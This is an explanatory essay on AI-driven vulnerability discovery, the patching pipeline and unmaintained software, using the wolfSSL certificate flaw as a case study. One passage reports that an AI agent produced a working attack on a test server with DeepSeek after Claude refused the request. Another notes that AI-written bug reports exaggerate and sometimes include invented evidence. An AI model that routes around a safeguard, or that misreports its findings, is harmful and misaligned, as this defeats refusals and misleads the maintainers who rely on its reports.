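# AI-driven vulnerability discovery and the problem of unmaintained legacy software

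## How a software flaw gets repaired, and where the process fails

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner did not permit, such as read a private file or take control of the machine. Large programs nearly always contain flaws. The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the program that removes the mistake, and much of the daily work of computer security is finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws. But a lot of the software in use either has no one writing patches for it or runs on machines whose owners have no practical way to install them. Such software runs in home routers, office servers and the computers that control pumps and power grids.

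Whether new discoveries help the owners of those machines depends on the steps between discovery and repair. This section follows a flaw from spring 2026, because most of those steps have public dates. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a library (ready-made code that other programs include) for encrypting network traffic. Manufacturers build wolfSSL into routers, smart-home sensors, games and industrial tools; Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* puts the total at about 5 billion devices and apps. The mistake was in how the library checked digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's bug-hunting programme, an attacker could have set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to a visitor.

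### From discovery to release

Nobody has a duty to look for flaws in other people's software. The wolfSSL flaw was in every version from 3.12.0 until 5.9.1, and Anthropic found it by running a model, Claude Mythos Preview, over more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. If nobody had looked, the flaw would have done no harm until an attacker found it. It would then have been a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before any fix exists.

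Someone must first reproduce a suspected flaw and judge how severe it is. Anthropic's own security staff did this for wolfSSL, and the company pays outside security firms to do it for many other findings. People who can do this work are in short supply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its public dashboard that it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. Unchecked findings either wait in a queue or are reported unverified, which leaves the recipient to check them.

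The report goes to the maintainer, meaning the person, team or company that accepts bug reports for a piece of software and publishes fixes. The timeline in *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public file on the flaw, shows that the report went out on 26 March 2026, the day Anthropic logged the finding, and that wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day.

Such reports are private by custom. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells only the maintainer and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days for a fix and, if the fix arrives in time, another 30 for people to install it (Willis, 2025). The team's *Reporting Transparency* list shows that the 90-day deadline still applied in the autumn of 2026, when a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October was given a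 deadline of 28 January 2027. Anthropic also allowed 90 days in 2026, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for reports sent from 1 January 2027 to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a target of 7 days where attackers are already using the flaw.

Sometimes the finder gets no answer or cannot find out whom to write to. Anthropic's rule is to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence and to publish when the deadline runs out. One such coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and software makers. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that a finder who cannot reach a maker may publish alone, and adds from experience that makers often become easier to reach once a flaw or two has been published without them. That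 is probably true of a neglectful company. But a deadline works by putting pressure on someone who can fix the flaw. If the project's author has moved on or the company has closed, the flaw becomes public with no patch.

Writing the fix is also the maintainer's job. A finder can propose one, and Anthropic attaches a candidate patch where it has one, but somebody who knows the project has to check whether the change breaks anything else and then add it to the project's own code, which fixes the flaw at its source. A maintainer can also decline, for instance because the flaw is real but in code that attackers cannot normally reach. CERT/CC holds that a refusal ends the finder's obligation to keep working through the maintainer, and that the finder may then publish.

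A fix in the project's code does little for people who install finished versions until the maintainer releases a new one. wolfSSL released version 5.9.1 on 8 April 2026, thirteen days after the report. A notice on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026), a group that works on open-source security, passed on wolfSSL's recommendation that users of the affected builds update.

The next day, wolfSSL published the flaw as CVE-2026-5194. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public label for one known flaw, which lets a hospital's IT department, a router maker and a security company be sure they are referring to the same one. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a CVE, so people who depend on their code may not learn that there is an update to install.

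The number usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10, which rises with the ease of an attack and the damage it could do. The CVE Program's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) lists a score of 9.3 from wolfSSL itself, in the "critical" band that begins at 9. The score doesn't account for any particular owner's circumstances. wolfSSL says the flaw matters only in copies of the library with certain other signature methods switched on, so the 5 billion figure measures how far the library has spread, and the number of exposed devices must be smaller. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 21 April.

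Anthropic held back its technical account until 2 June, 55 days after the release, to give people time to install the new version. Most of them could not get it directly from wolfSSL.

### From release to the running machine

Most people who use wolfSSL got it as part of a router or an operating system. Engineers call the original project "upstream" and the products and users that take its code "downstream". When the original project releases a fixed version, each downstream maker has to notice it, fit it into its own product, test the result and ship it. Willis calls the delay between the upstream fix and its release by downstream makers the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero now announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw in a given product, without technical details, so that downstream makers know to watch for a fix. CERT/CC points out that upstream developers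 often don't know who their downstream makers are.

Debian, a free operating system that many servers run, shows how uneven this step can be even where people are paying attention. Its volunteers maintain several releases at once and often cannot switch to the newest wolfSSL, since other programs may rely on the old version's behaviour. Instead they write a backport, which adapts the fix from the new version to the older one. An undated page of Debian's tracker, *CVE-2026-5194*, lists Debian 12 as repaired, but only for machines that take updates from the separate security channel. It lists the newer Debian 13 and the older Debian 11 as still vulnerable, and next to those two the volunteers had written "Minor issue". The page gives no reason for a judgement so far from wolfSSL's rating of 9.3, but wolfSSL rated what the flaw could do in general, while Debian had to decide how urgently its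 own users needed a separate update.

Debian's changelog dates the Debian 13 backport to 5 July 2026, 88 days after wolfSSL's release (Debian, 2026). A later Debian tracker page, *CVE-2026-6094*, lists the backported version as the current one in Debian 13.

A fix takes a longer route to small devices. Many manufacturers build their software with Buildroot, a toolkit for assembling compact Linux systems. *CVE-2026-5194*, an automated table from the embedded software company Mind, lists Buildroot's 2025.02 series as already using wolfSSL 5.9.1, which includes the fix. The fix reaches customers only if the manufacturer rebuilds the device's software with the updated toolkit and offers them the result.

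The last step is installing the update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns this step only to the deployer, meaning whoever runs the machine, and not to the finder, reporter, vendor or coordinator. Phones and web browsers mostly update themselves, but a router may wait for its owner to log in and press a button, and many owners don't know the button exists. Until someone installs the update, the machine remains vulnerable, and in one respect it is at greater risk than before because the flaw is now public knowledge.

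Patch latency is the time between the report of a flaw and the installation of its fix on running machines. For a Debian 13 machine that relies on Debian's own copy of wolfSSL, it was at least 101 days, of which the maintainer's work on the fix took thirteen. This was a good case, because the company that earns its income from the library replied the same day, and Debian, a volunteer project, keeps public records of what it has and has not repaired.

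### Four things "unmaintained" can mean

Unmaintained software is software in use that nobody publishes fixes for, either for the whole product or for the installed version. People also use the word more loosely for machines that go without fixes for other reasons. The term covers four situations, and the repair process fails at different points in them.

Sometimes the developers have abandoned the project. For example, a volunteer might write a small add-on that puts a calendar on a website, then lose interest and stop reading email about it, while clubs and shops go on using it. Nobody then reads the private report of a flaw. If the code is open, any competent programmer can write a patch, but an outsider doesn't control where users get their updates, so the patch has no obvious way to reach them.

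In other cases, developers still maintain a project but older versions of it no longer get fixes. wolfSSL fixed a later flaw in version 5.9.2, but the flaw remains open in Debian 12 because Debian has stopped supporting the wolfSSL package in that release. Debian's *CVE-2026-7531* lists the package there as "end-of-life". End of life is the date after which a maker stops issuing security fixes for a product or version. A small firm whose office server runs Debian 12 with that package therefore got the fix for the certificate flaw but will not get this one under the current plan. The firm can move to a newer release, at its own expense and with some risk to whatever else the server does.

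A maker can also discontinue a product or go out of business. The usual example is a home router that still works well five years after the manufacturer's last update. Even if wolfSSL itself is well maintained, the copy inside the router stays as it was on the day of that update. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices*, an advisory for companies, warns that older or unsupported devices may never receive the fix and can then only be isolated and monitored. Isolation is a form of containment, which means limiting who can reach a flawed machine, or what it can do, without repairing it.

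The CVE Program, which runs the numbering system for software flaws, also covers flaws in products that their makers no longer support. Under its *Process for Assigning CVE IDs to End-of-Life (EOL) Products*, the maker has no obligation to check or fix these flaws, but the program will still issue a number once a valid flaw is public, so that people who still run the product know that it is vulnerable and that no patch is coming. Under its *End of Life EOL Assignment Process*, the maker gets the first chance to issue the number but cannot block it, and the entry is tagged "Unsupported When Assigned". A discovery can therefore lead to a warning even when it cannot lead to a repair, though the warning's usefulness depends on whether the owner hears of it and can act on it.

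In the remaining situation, the software is still maintained and a fix exists, but the operator cannot install it. For example, a town's waterworks might run a pump controller day and night. The controller's maker has published an update, but installing it means stopping the pump, and the town has no second pump. Until the update is installed, an attacker can exploit the flaw just as if the software had been abandoned.

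### What AI changed

Finding a serious flaw used to take an expert days or months, and this set the pace for the rest of the repair process. Discovery is now much faster, but the later steps have not sped up to match. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher whom wolfSSL credits with the certificate report, said in a video quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. Anthropic describes the bottleneck as the human capacity to check, report and patch, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to them. Willison also quotes a developer who found many of the new reports "really good" and was spending hours a day on them. AI can write patches as well, and companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own code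 fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. But the abandoned add-on, the orphaned router and the pump that cannot stop have no such owner with both the authority to change the code and the means to install the change.

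## Three views on finding flaws in old software

People who work on software security disagree about what defenders should do now that flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Some want to keep searching as fast as possible, because attackers will soon have the same tools. Others, many of them maintainers, think the bottleneck is now repair, so more findings mostly add to the backlog and may tip off attackers. A third group expects that much old equipment will never be patched, and would rather put the effort into isolating or replacing it.

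Most of this argument concerns maintained software, such as web browsers and Linux. All three positions look different for an abandoned website add-on or a router whose maker has gone out of business, but their supporters have seldom explained how.

### Find the flaws before attackers do

Anthropic based Project Glasswing on the view that defenders had a limited time to find flaws before attackers did. In May 2026 the company predicted that many AI companies would soon have models as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, and said that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Once someone released such a model without safeguards, it said, almost anyone could attack flawed software cheaply and easily. To let defenders look first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software and did not release it to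 the public.

The approach worked well where the partner owned the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. In open-source projects, outside security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious and judged 1,587 to be real.

Part of the forecast came true within months. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, an article by Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, describes an August keynote by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University. His team of undergraduates measured its results against a press report that Mythos had found 479 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Using older GPT models, the team found about 300. It found about 600 after organising the models' work more like Mythos's, and about 1,000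 after training them on the properties of known flaws. The team could not write up its findings fast enough to keep pace, so the totals may include some that nobody had fully checked. Still, students with older models achieved results in the range of Mythos, which Anthropic was restricting, and a criminal group or a government could presumably do the same.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had backed automated searching before Glasswing began. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, had teams build systems that find and patch flaws by themselves. According to *DRISHTI*, a paper on auditing mobile-network software (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026), systems from seven teams analysed 54 million lines of code, found 86% of the flaws planted there for the contest, and patched 68% of those they found, at an average cost of $152 per task. At that price,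 defenders can afford to search old code that nobody would have paid an expert to read.

Anscombe draws the hopeful conclusion that AI might get through thirty years of old software, which people could never have done, and that only better models would then find new flaws. Developers would meanwhile use the same tools to fix new software before releasing it. Anscombe admits that this may be a dream, but there is some evidence that rechecking old code uncovers flaws. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its programme for open-source projects, reports a flaw that had sat for 23 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for careful security review.

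The catalogue gets shorter only if somebody repairs the flaws that the search finds. In abandoned code nobody does, so the number of flaws stays the same while more of them become known. The Arizona results also suggest that the search is far from finding every flaw, since the count for a single, heavily studied program more than tripled as the team improved its methods.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published two weeks after Anthropic's report, the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none had a patch. He also found something "fishy" in the data and objected to Anthropic's withholding of details. Anthropic said that most maintainers were still within the 90 days it allowed them, and that publishing details early would put users at risk. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 confirmed fixes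 among 26,153 findings, although the number has risen since.

None of the three programmes offers much for code with no maintainer. Anthropic's May report doesn't discuss such code. It attributes slow repair to overloaded volunteers and offers them help sorting vulnerability reports, which is no use to a project without volunteers. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, flaws in those projects are eventually published. OpenAI writes that "discovery alone does not protect users", and its programme starts each project by consulting the maintainer, who decides which patches go in. This is a sensible way to treat volunteers, but it leaves out projects without a maintainer. DARPA's contest tested whether machines could write patches for planted flaws, but not whether projects would accept the patches or users would install them.

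For abandoned software, then, the case for searching first has to rest on owners being better off knowing about a flaw they can't fix. Sometimes they are, as when a shop learns that its website calendar is unsafe and deletes it. But news of a flaw in a router doesn't help an owner who never hears it, and it gives a target to any attacker who does.

### Repair is the limit

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one got one a month. By March 2026 some projects were getting hundreds at once, Robinson said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and many of the senders did not know enough to answer a maintainer's questions.

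In its February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, gives the economic reason why this hurts. The post complains that whoever sends a report may get the credit while the maintainer gets the work. AI has made sending a report nearly effortless, but it has done much less to reduce the work of reading one, testing the claim and deciding what to do.

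Better reports do not remove the difficulty, as the history of curl shows. curl is a data-transfer tool that comes with most computers and phones. By February the project had ended its cash rewards for bug reports, because AI-generated reports had multiplied and each took hours to check. By April the reports were better, but the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining of a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted by Willison). In June the project was suspending its channels for vulnerability reports for a month. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) admits to having argued at first that this went too far. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, had taught new members that a vulnerability report, unlike any other message from the public, always deserves an answer. On reflection, Valsorda could no longer show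 that answering these reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

A shortage of volunteers is only part of the explanation, since Microsoft has also fallen behind on bugs in code that it owns and pays people to fix. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. At a mid-May meeting described in a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August, a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

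By November GitHub and Microsoft were sorting findings themselves before sending them on. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. An unsorted list would have left much of that work to the projects. Cooper Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, wants companies to go further and give open-source projects money and people.

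Holders of this view rarely mention that a flood of reports meant to make software safer can leave it unmaintained, if volunteers quit and nobody replaces them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects rank burnout as their top concern. The survey covered careless AI-generated contributions in general, so it can't show how much of the strain comes from security reports. *Exit Music for a Film* (Bassi, 2026) describes a year of dealing with AI-made material at GNOME, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux desktop. Bassi had had enough by November, and found the security reports worse than the rest because all of them were sent in the hope of the publicity that comes with a CVE.

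#### Whether reports help attackers

Maintainers also worry that the repair process reveals flaws to attackers. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge professor who helps maintain software for the OCaml programming language, describes a case from August. A user had privately reported a flaw in an OCaml web library, and Madhavapeddy posted the proposed fix publicly for review. Review would normally take a few days, with a release a week or two later. Within about ten minutes of the post, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving automated probes for that kind of flaw.

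Websites receive automated probes constantly, so the timing might be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's other observation is stronger evidence. Given only a rough idea of the problem, the professor's own AI agent found several related flaws in the library and showed in under a minute that an attack would work on a test server. Anthropic's Claude Fable had blocked the request on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, carried it out. This evidence comes from one flaw and one experienced programmer. If it is typical, though, a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a project's code may be enough to start an attack, and keeping the full report secret will protect users less than it used to.

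A public description makes a software flaw much easier to exploit. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited thirteen of fifteen flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, and one (7%) without them. Later models need less help, but the comparison is directly relevant to abandoned software, where the description is published without a patch.

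Old versions of maintained projects have a similar problem. The November podcast *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a version that people have installed. Nisimi calls these "backport gaps". Spotting them used to be very hard and is now very easy. That helps a project that still supports the old version see which backports it needs to make. It doesn't help the office server on Debian 12, which will get no backport, and anyone who compares the old version with the repaired one can find the flaw.

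#### Replies from people who want the reports

Michael Catanzaro (2026), in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, gives the best answer to the maintainers' complaint, partly because he concedes most of it. Catanzaro ran security tracking at GNOME, so he and Bassi were dealing with the same influx of reports. He agrees that AI-written reports are long-winded, that they often exaggerate and occasionally include invented evidence, and that even good ones can overwhelm volunteers in large numbers. Even when a report includes a fix, a maintainer still has to review it. But he considers scanning unavoidable, because he argues that attackers will look for GNOME's flaws if the project doesn't. GNOME's developers constantly make small mistakes, and they write mostly in programming languages where such mistakes cause serious flaws. Linux now has enough users to be worth attacking,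 and AI has made attacks easier to build.

He also thinks that refusing the reports would backfire. Nearly all vulnerability reports now contain AI-generated text, so banning such text in effect bans vulnerability reports. Finders are volunteers too, and if a project asks them to rewrite everything by hand, they will go elsewhere or publish their findings without involving the project.

A more surprising argument comes from GNOME, where Catanzaro shortened the secrecy period from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August onwards. According to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*, maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or did not fix it before the deadline at all, so the extra two months achieved little. *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) adds that people who don't normally work on a project sometimes try to fix a flaw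 once it has a CVE. For a project with no active maintainer, then, publishing a flaw may be the only way to attract someone to fix it. But outsiders only sometimes try, and GNOME is a large community with many programmers and someone who can still accept an outsider's patch. A calendar add-on whose author has vanished may have no programmers nearby and nobody to accept a patch.

The same post mentions a more radical policy at the Linux kernel project, which immediately publishes reports that appear to be AI-generated, on the assumption that attackers already know about any flaw that AI can find. Catanzaro found this extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to drop all other work.

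Where a program still has maintainers, the person reporting a flaw can take on much of the work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) covers the first week of a programme that the security firm runs with OpenAI. The firm's engineers checked each finding before passing it on and offered 64 sets of code changes to 19 projects, of which maintainers had already accepted 37. Some of these added tests or long-wanted features rather than fixing security flaws. The maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web programs, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of a private report. curl was among the programme's first participants, in the same month that Valsorda was writing about its closed reporting channels. Its maintainers were evidently willing to accept help if it came with engineers who would do some of the work. But Trail of Bits put dozens of engineers on those 19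 projects, and nobody has proposed that level of staffing for the thousands of small programs that no longer have maintainers.

Valsorda answers the worry about arming attackers by pointing out that they can run the models too, and probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false alarms. This is only partly reassuring, because a maintainer has to check every report, since any of them could be serious, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works.

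### Contain or replace

The chief executive of Forescout, a security company, argues that old equipment will never be fully patched, so owners should isolate it or retire it. Forescout sells products that identify the devices on a network and restrict what they can connect to, so it profits when owners accept this argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

Suppose the pump controller that the waterworks cannot stop contains twenty serious flaws, any one of which is enough for an attacker. Finding fifteen of them doesn't help the town while it can't install the patches, and even if it could, five would remain. A rule that lets only the control-room computer connect to the controller makes all twenty harder to reach, including those nobody has discovered. Replacing the controller removes all twenty, and although the new one will have flaws of its own, it will also have a maker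 who fixes them.

On this reasoning, discoveries lose value as they accumulate. The first serious flaw found in an unsupported device shows the owner that it is unsafe. The tenth hardly changes what the owner should do, which is to isolate the device or get rid of it. The argument holds whether or not attackers would have found the flaws themselves, and containment does not depend on a maintainer's spare time.

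Support for it comes from inside the find-first camp. Anthropic calls for faster patching but also recommends the basic controls published by the US standards institute NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, because they help "without depending on any single patch landing in time". These include safer default network settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs that help staff notice an intruder. Anthropic presents these controls as protection until a patch arrives, but they are the main defence for software that will never get one.

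Anscombe points out that rushed patching has its own risks. If the number of patches keeps growing, some organisations will leave more of them uninstalled and others will install them without testing, which can break systems that depend on the patched software. An office can usually recover from a failed update by restoring the previous day's backup, but recovery is harder for a waterworks with only one pump.

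Containment suits some kinds of old software much better than others. A pump controller needs to connect to very few machines, so it is easier to isolate. A shop's website has to be open to strangers, so the owner can't block attackers from reaching an abandoned add-on without also blocking customers, and the practical remedy is to remove the add-on. Household routers sit directly between the home and the internet, and most owners don't have a second device to put in front of them or the knowledge to set one up, so the advice amounts to buying a new router.

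Isolating a device also depends on knowing how it could be attacked. Owners usually start by blocking incoming connections, but that would do little about the wolfSSL flaw, because an attacker exploiting it would pose as a site that the device contacts. An owner would have to restrict outgoing connections instead, and would know to do so only because someone had found the flaw and published what it did. Discoveries can also help an operator with two hundred old devices and a small budget decide which to isolate or replace first. So people who want to contain old equipment have some use for a search, though a few well-described flaws would help them more than a long list.

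There are also two practical problems. The firewalls and gateways that protect old machines from intruders are software too, with flaws of their own, and they only work if somebody patches and maintains them. Replacement takes money and planning, so a town that accepts today that it must replace its controller will probably still be running it next year.

### What the disagreement turns on

The harm from publishing a flaw in abandoned code depends largely on whether attackers would find it anyway. Catanzaro and the Linux kernel project assume that they would. If so, publication does little harm, because attackers have the flaw already or soon will, and owners at least get a warning. But if two searches of the same code usually turn up different flaws, publication gives attackers ones they lacked. When a program contains only a few flaws, separate searchers will keep finding the same ones,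 and defenders could plausibly find them all. In a program with thousands, attackers and defenders can each find different flaws, and defenders may never finish. So the claim that attackers will find the flaws anyway and the hope that defenders can find them all are both most plausible if flaws are scarce. The Arizona team's thousand in one program suggests that they may not be scarce in large, complicated software.

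Another question is how many of the flaws AI finds get fixed. A single overall rate would hide the most important difference here, between projects that respond to reports the same day and projects where nobody reads them.

How fast fixes arrive matters as much as whether they arrive. The update for the Debian 13 machine in the wolfSSL case took at least 101 days to arrive, while Madhavapeddy thinks he saw the first probes in ten minutes. If attackers are routinely that quick, many fixes counted as successes in the statistics reached users too late.

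The maintainers' case assumes that the human capacity to check, write and release fixes will stay roughly the same. AI might change that, since DARPA's contestants could already generate many patches automatically in 2025. But someone must still have the authority to release a patch, and if the software's maker is gone, it is unclear who could give an AI system that authority, however good its patches are.

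The three views differ on who has to act. Searching first puts the work on AI companies and researchers. If the main constraint is repair, the work falls to maintainers and the companies that use their code for free. Containment leaves it to whoever runs the machine, who may be a water engineer or a family with an old router and may not know that the software inside has been abandoned.

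## Whether attackers would find the same flaws anyway

The Linux kernel project immediately publishes flaws that appear to have been found by AI, because its developers assume that attackers already know about them. Whether the same policy makes sense for unmaintained software depends mostly on whether attackers already know about its flaws too.

### A threshold test

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose 900 machines run a program with one undiscovered flaw. Let p be the chance that attackers find and use the flaw if defenders never look for it, q the chance that they use it on unpatched machines once it is public, and a the share of machines whose owners patch in time. If defenders never look, attackers break into 900 × p machines on average. If defenders find the flaw and publish it, attackers break into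 900 × (1 − a) × q. Publishing helps when the second number is smaller, which means

(1 − a)q < p, or equivalently a > 1 − p/q.

If attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own (p = 0.2) and a 60% chance of exploiting it after publication (q = 0.6), keeping it secret leads to 180 compromised machines on average. Publishing it leads to 540 if nobody patches, and matches secrecy only if 600 of the 900 owners patch. If p is 0.55 instead, only 75 owners, or about 8%, need to patch.

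When nobody writes a patch, publishing a flaw never helps by itself, because it can't make attackers less likely to know about the flaw. Attackers who would have found it by themselves can also read about it. At best, publication makes no difference.

The test doesn't account for when an attack happens. An attack five years from now is less bad than one next month, especially on old equipment, because owners will have thrown much of it away by then. The test also leaves out owners who unplug a router or cut a pump controller off from the internet, which makes them safe without a patch. For software that nobody fixes, *a* can be above zero only if these owners are counted. Private fixes would change the result too, because a maker who repairs a flaw without announcing it can protect machines while revealing less to attackers. The test also omits the cost of searching for flaws, patching them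 and replacing equipment.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have argued about the probability of rediscovery since at least 2004, when Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compared the expected damage from publishing a flaw with that from keeping it quiet. Suppose a flaw does damage S while attackers exploit it in secret and damage P once it is public. Publishing causes P for certain. Keeping quiet causes both S and P, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability r. Publishing therefore does less expected damage when r(S + P) > P. If S is a quarter of P, r has to be above 80%.

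To estimate the chance of rediscovery, Rescorla looked at whether finders were using up the supply of flaws, since rediscovery is likely only if the supply is small. Rescorla grouped 1,391 flaws in widely used programs such as Windows and Linux by the year developers introduced them. The rate of discovery fell clearly in only one of the four yearly groups. Pooling all the flaws, which exaggerates any decline, gave the supply a half-life of about two and a half years at best. Rescorla could not rule out that the supply was staying constant, and concluded that nobody had shown enough benefit from finding and publishing flaws to justify the effort.

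Rescorla also argued that publishing can be a mistake even if attackers eventually find every flaw, because later harm is preferable to harm now. With the pooled estimate and future damage discounted by 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more damage when attackers find it first. The calculation assumed that the number of vulnerable machines stays the same. For a discontinued router, that number falls every year, which strengthens the case for not publishing.

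In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment replied by counting flaws that more than one person had found. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders with 182 flaws, and Ozment could confirm that 14 of them (7.7%) had been found independently by two or three people. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder could be credited only while Microsoft was still preparing the patch, which usually took less than three months, and the company may not have credited every repeat.

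Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) made the larger count in *Taking Stock*, collecting more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. They revised their first version because it had counted duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically. After checking the records by hand and keeping only cases with two different finders, they put the rediscovery rate at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Finders evidently tend to look in the same places at the same time. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

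If p were 12.7% and q stayed at the invented 0.6, owners would have to patch 79% of machines before publishing helped. But the rate Herr and colleagues measured is not quite p. It covers people who reported flaws to the maker, whereas an attacker has to find a flaw and also think it worth using. On the other hand, they stopped counting once the maker fixed a flaw, while a flaw in abandoned software stays open for as long as anyone runs it.

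*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-days that their finders had kept secret, and the attack programs written for them. Almost 40% were still unknown to the public. A quarter stayed secret for less than eighteen months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on whether governments should reveal the flaws they hold, gives an average life expectancy of 6.9 years and a risk of becoming public in the first ninety days of below 1%. It cautions that the sample was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often a hostile government finds one and keeps it secret.

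These rates look low partly because they cover short periods. In Herr, Ablon and colleagues' *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a session at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, Ablon herself warned that the rate depends on the interval chosen. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record in finding and fixing flaws, quotes an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant annual rate, that would be about 44% over ten years. A browser flaw rarely stays open that long, but a router or pump controller can easily run for ten years after its maker's last update. So the older research, which many people read as showing that rediscovery is rare, is less reassuring for abandoned equipment than for the products it covered.

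### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Rescorla's doubts that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking led Ozment and Schechter to study OpenBSD, whose developers had made security a priority for years. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they traced each of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and they estimated with a statistical model that people had found about two thirds of them. The decline was slow, as at least 2.6 years passed before half of the flaws eventually reported had come to light. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking, so some of the decline may be due to waning interest.

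In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

Such results depend heavily on the methods available at the time. Both searches of OpenBSD's early years missed a flaw that Niels Provos introduced in November 1998, and nobody reported it until Anthropic's Mythos found it 27 years later. The flaw was present for almost the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their model could estimate how many more flaws people would find by similar methods, but not how many those methods would miss. Better methods make more flaws findable, and the Arizona State team's rising count for the Linux kernel is another example of this.

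Public records for 2026 contain no sign that flaws are running out. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and the monthly figure was still rising in October. Where they could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. They could date very little of the faulty code outside the Linux kernel, so they can't say much about most old software.

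Even if the supply shrinks, it will shrink only in software that somebody repairs. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI will clear out the obvious flaws first. In a maintained program, attackers would then be left with the obscure ones, which two searchers are less likely to find independently. In an abandoned program the obvious flaws remain, so an attacker who starts looking next year will probably find the same ones a defender found this year. For those flaws, p may be much closer to q than the browser data suggests.

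### Searching with AI

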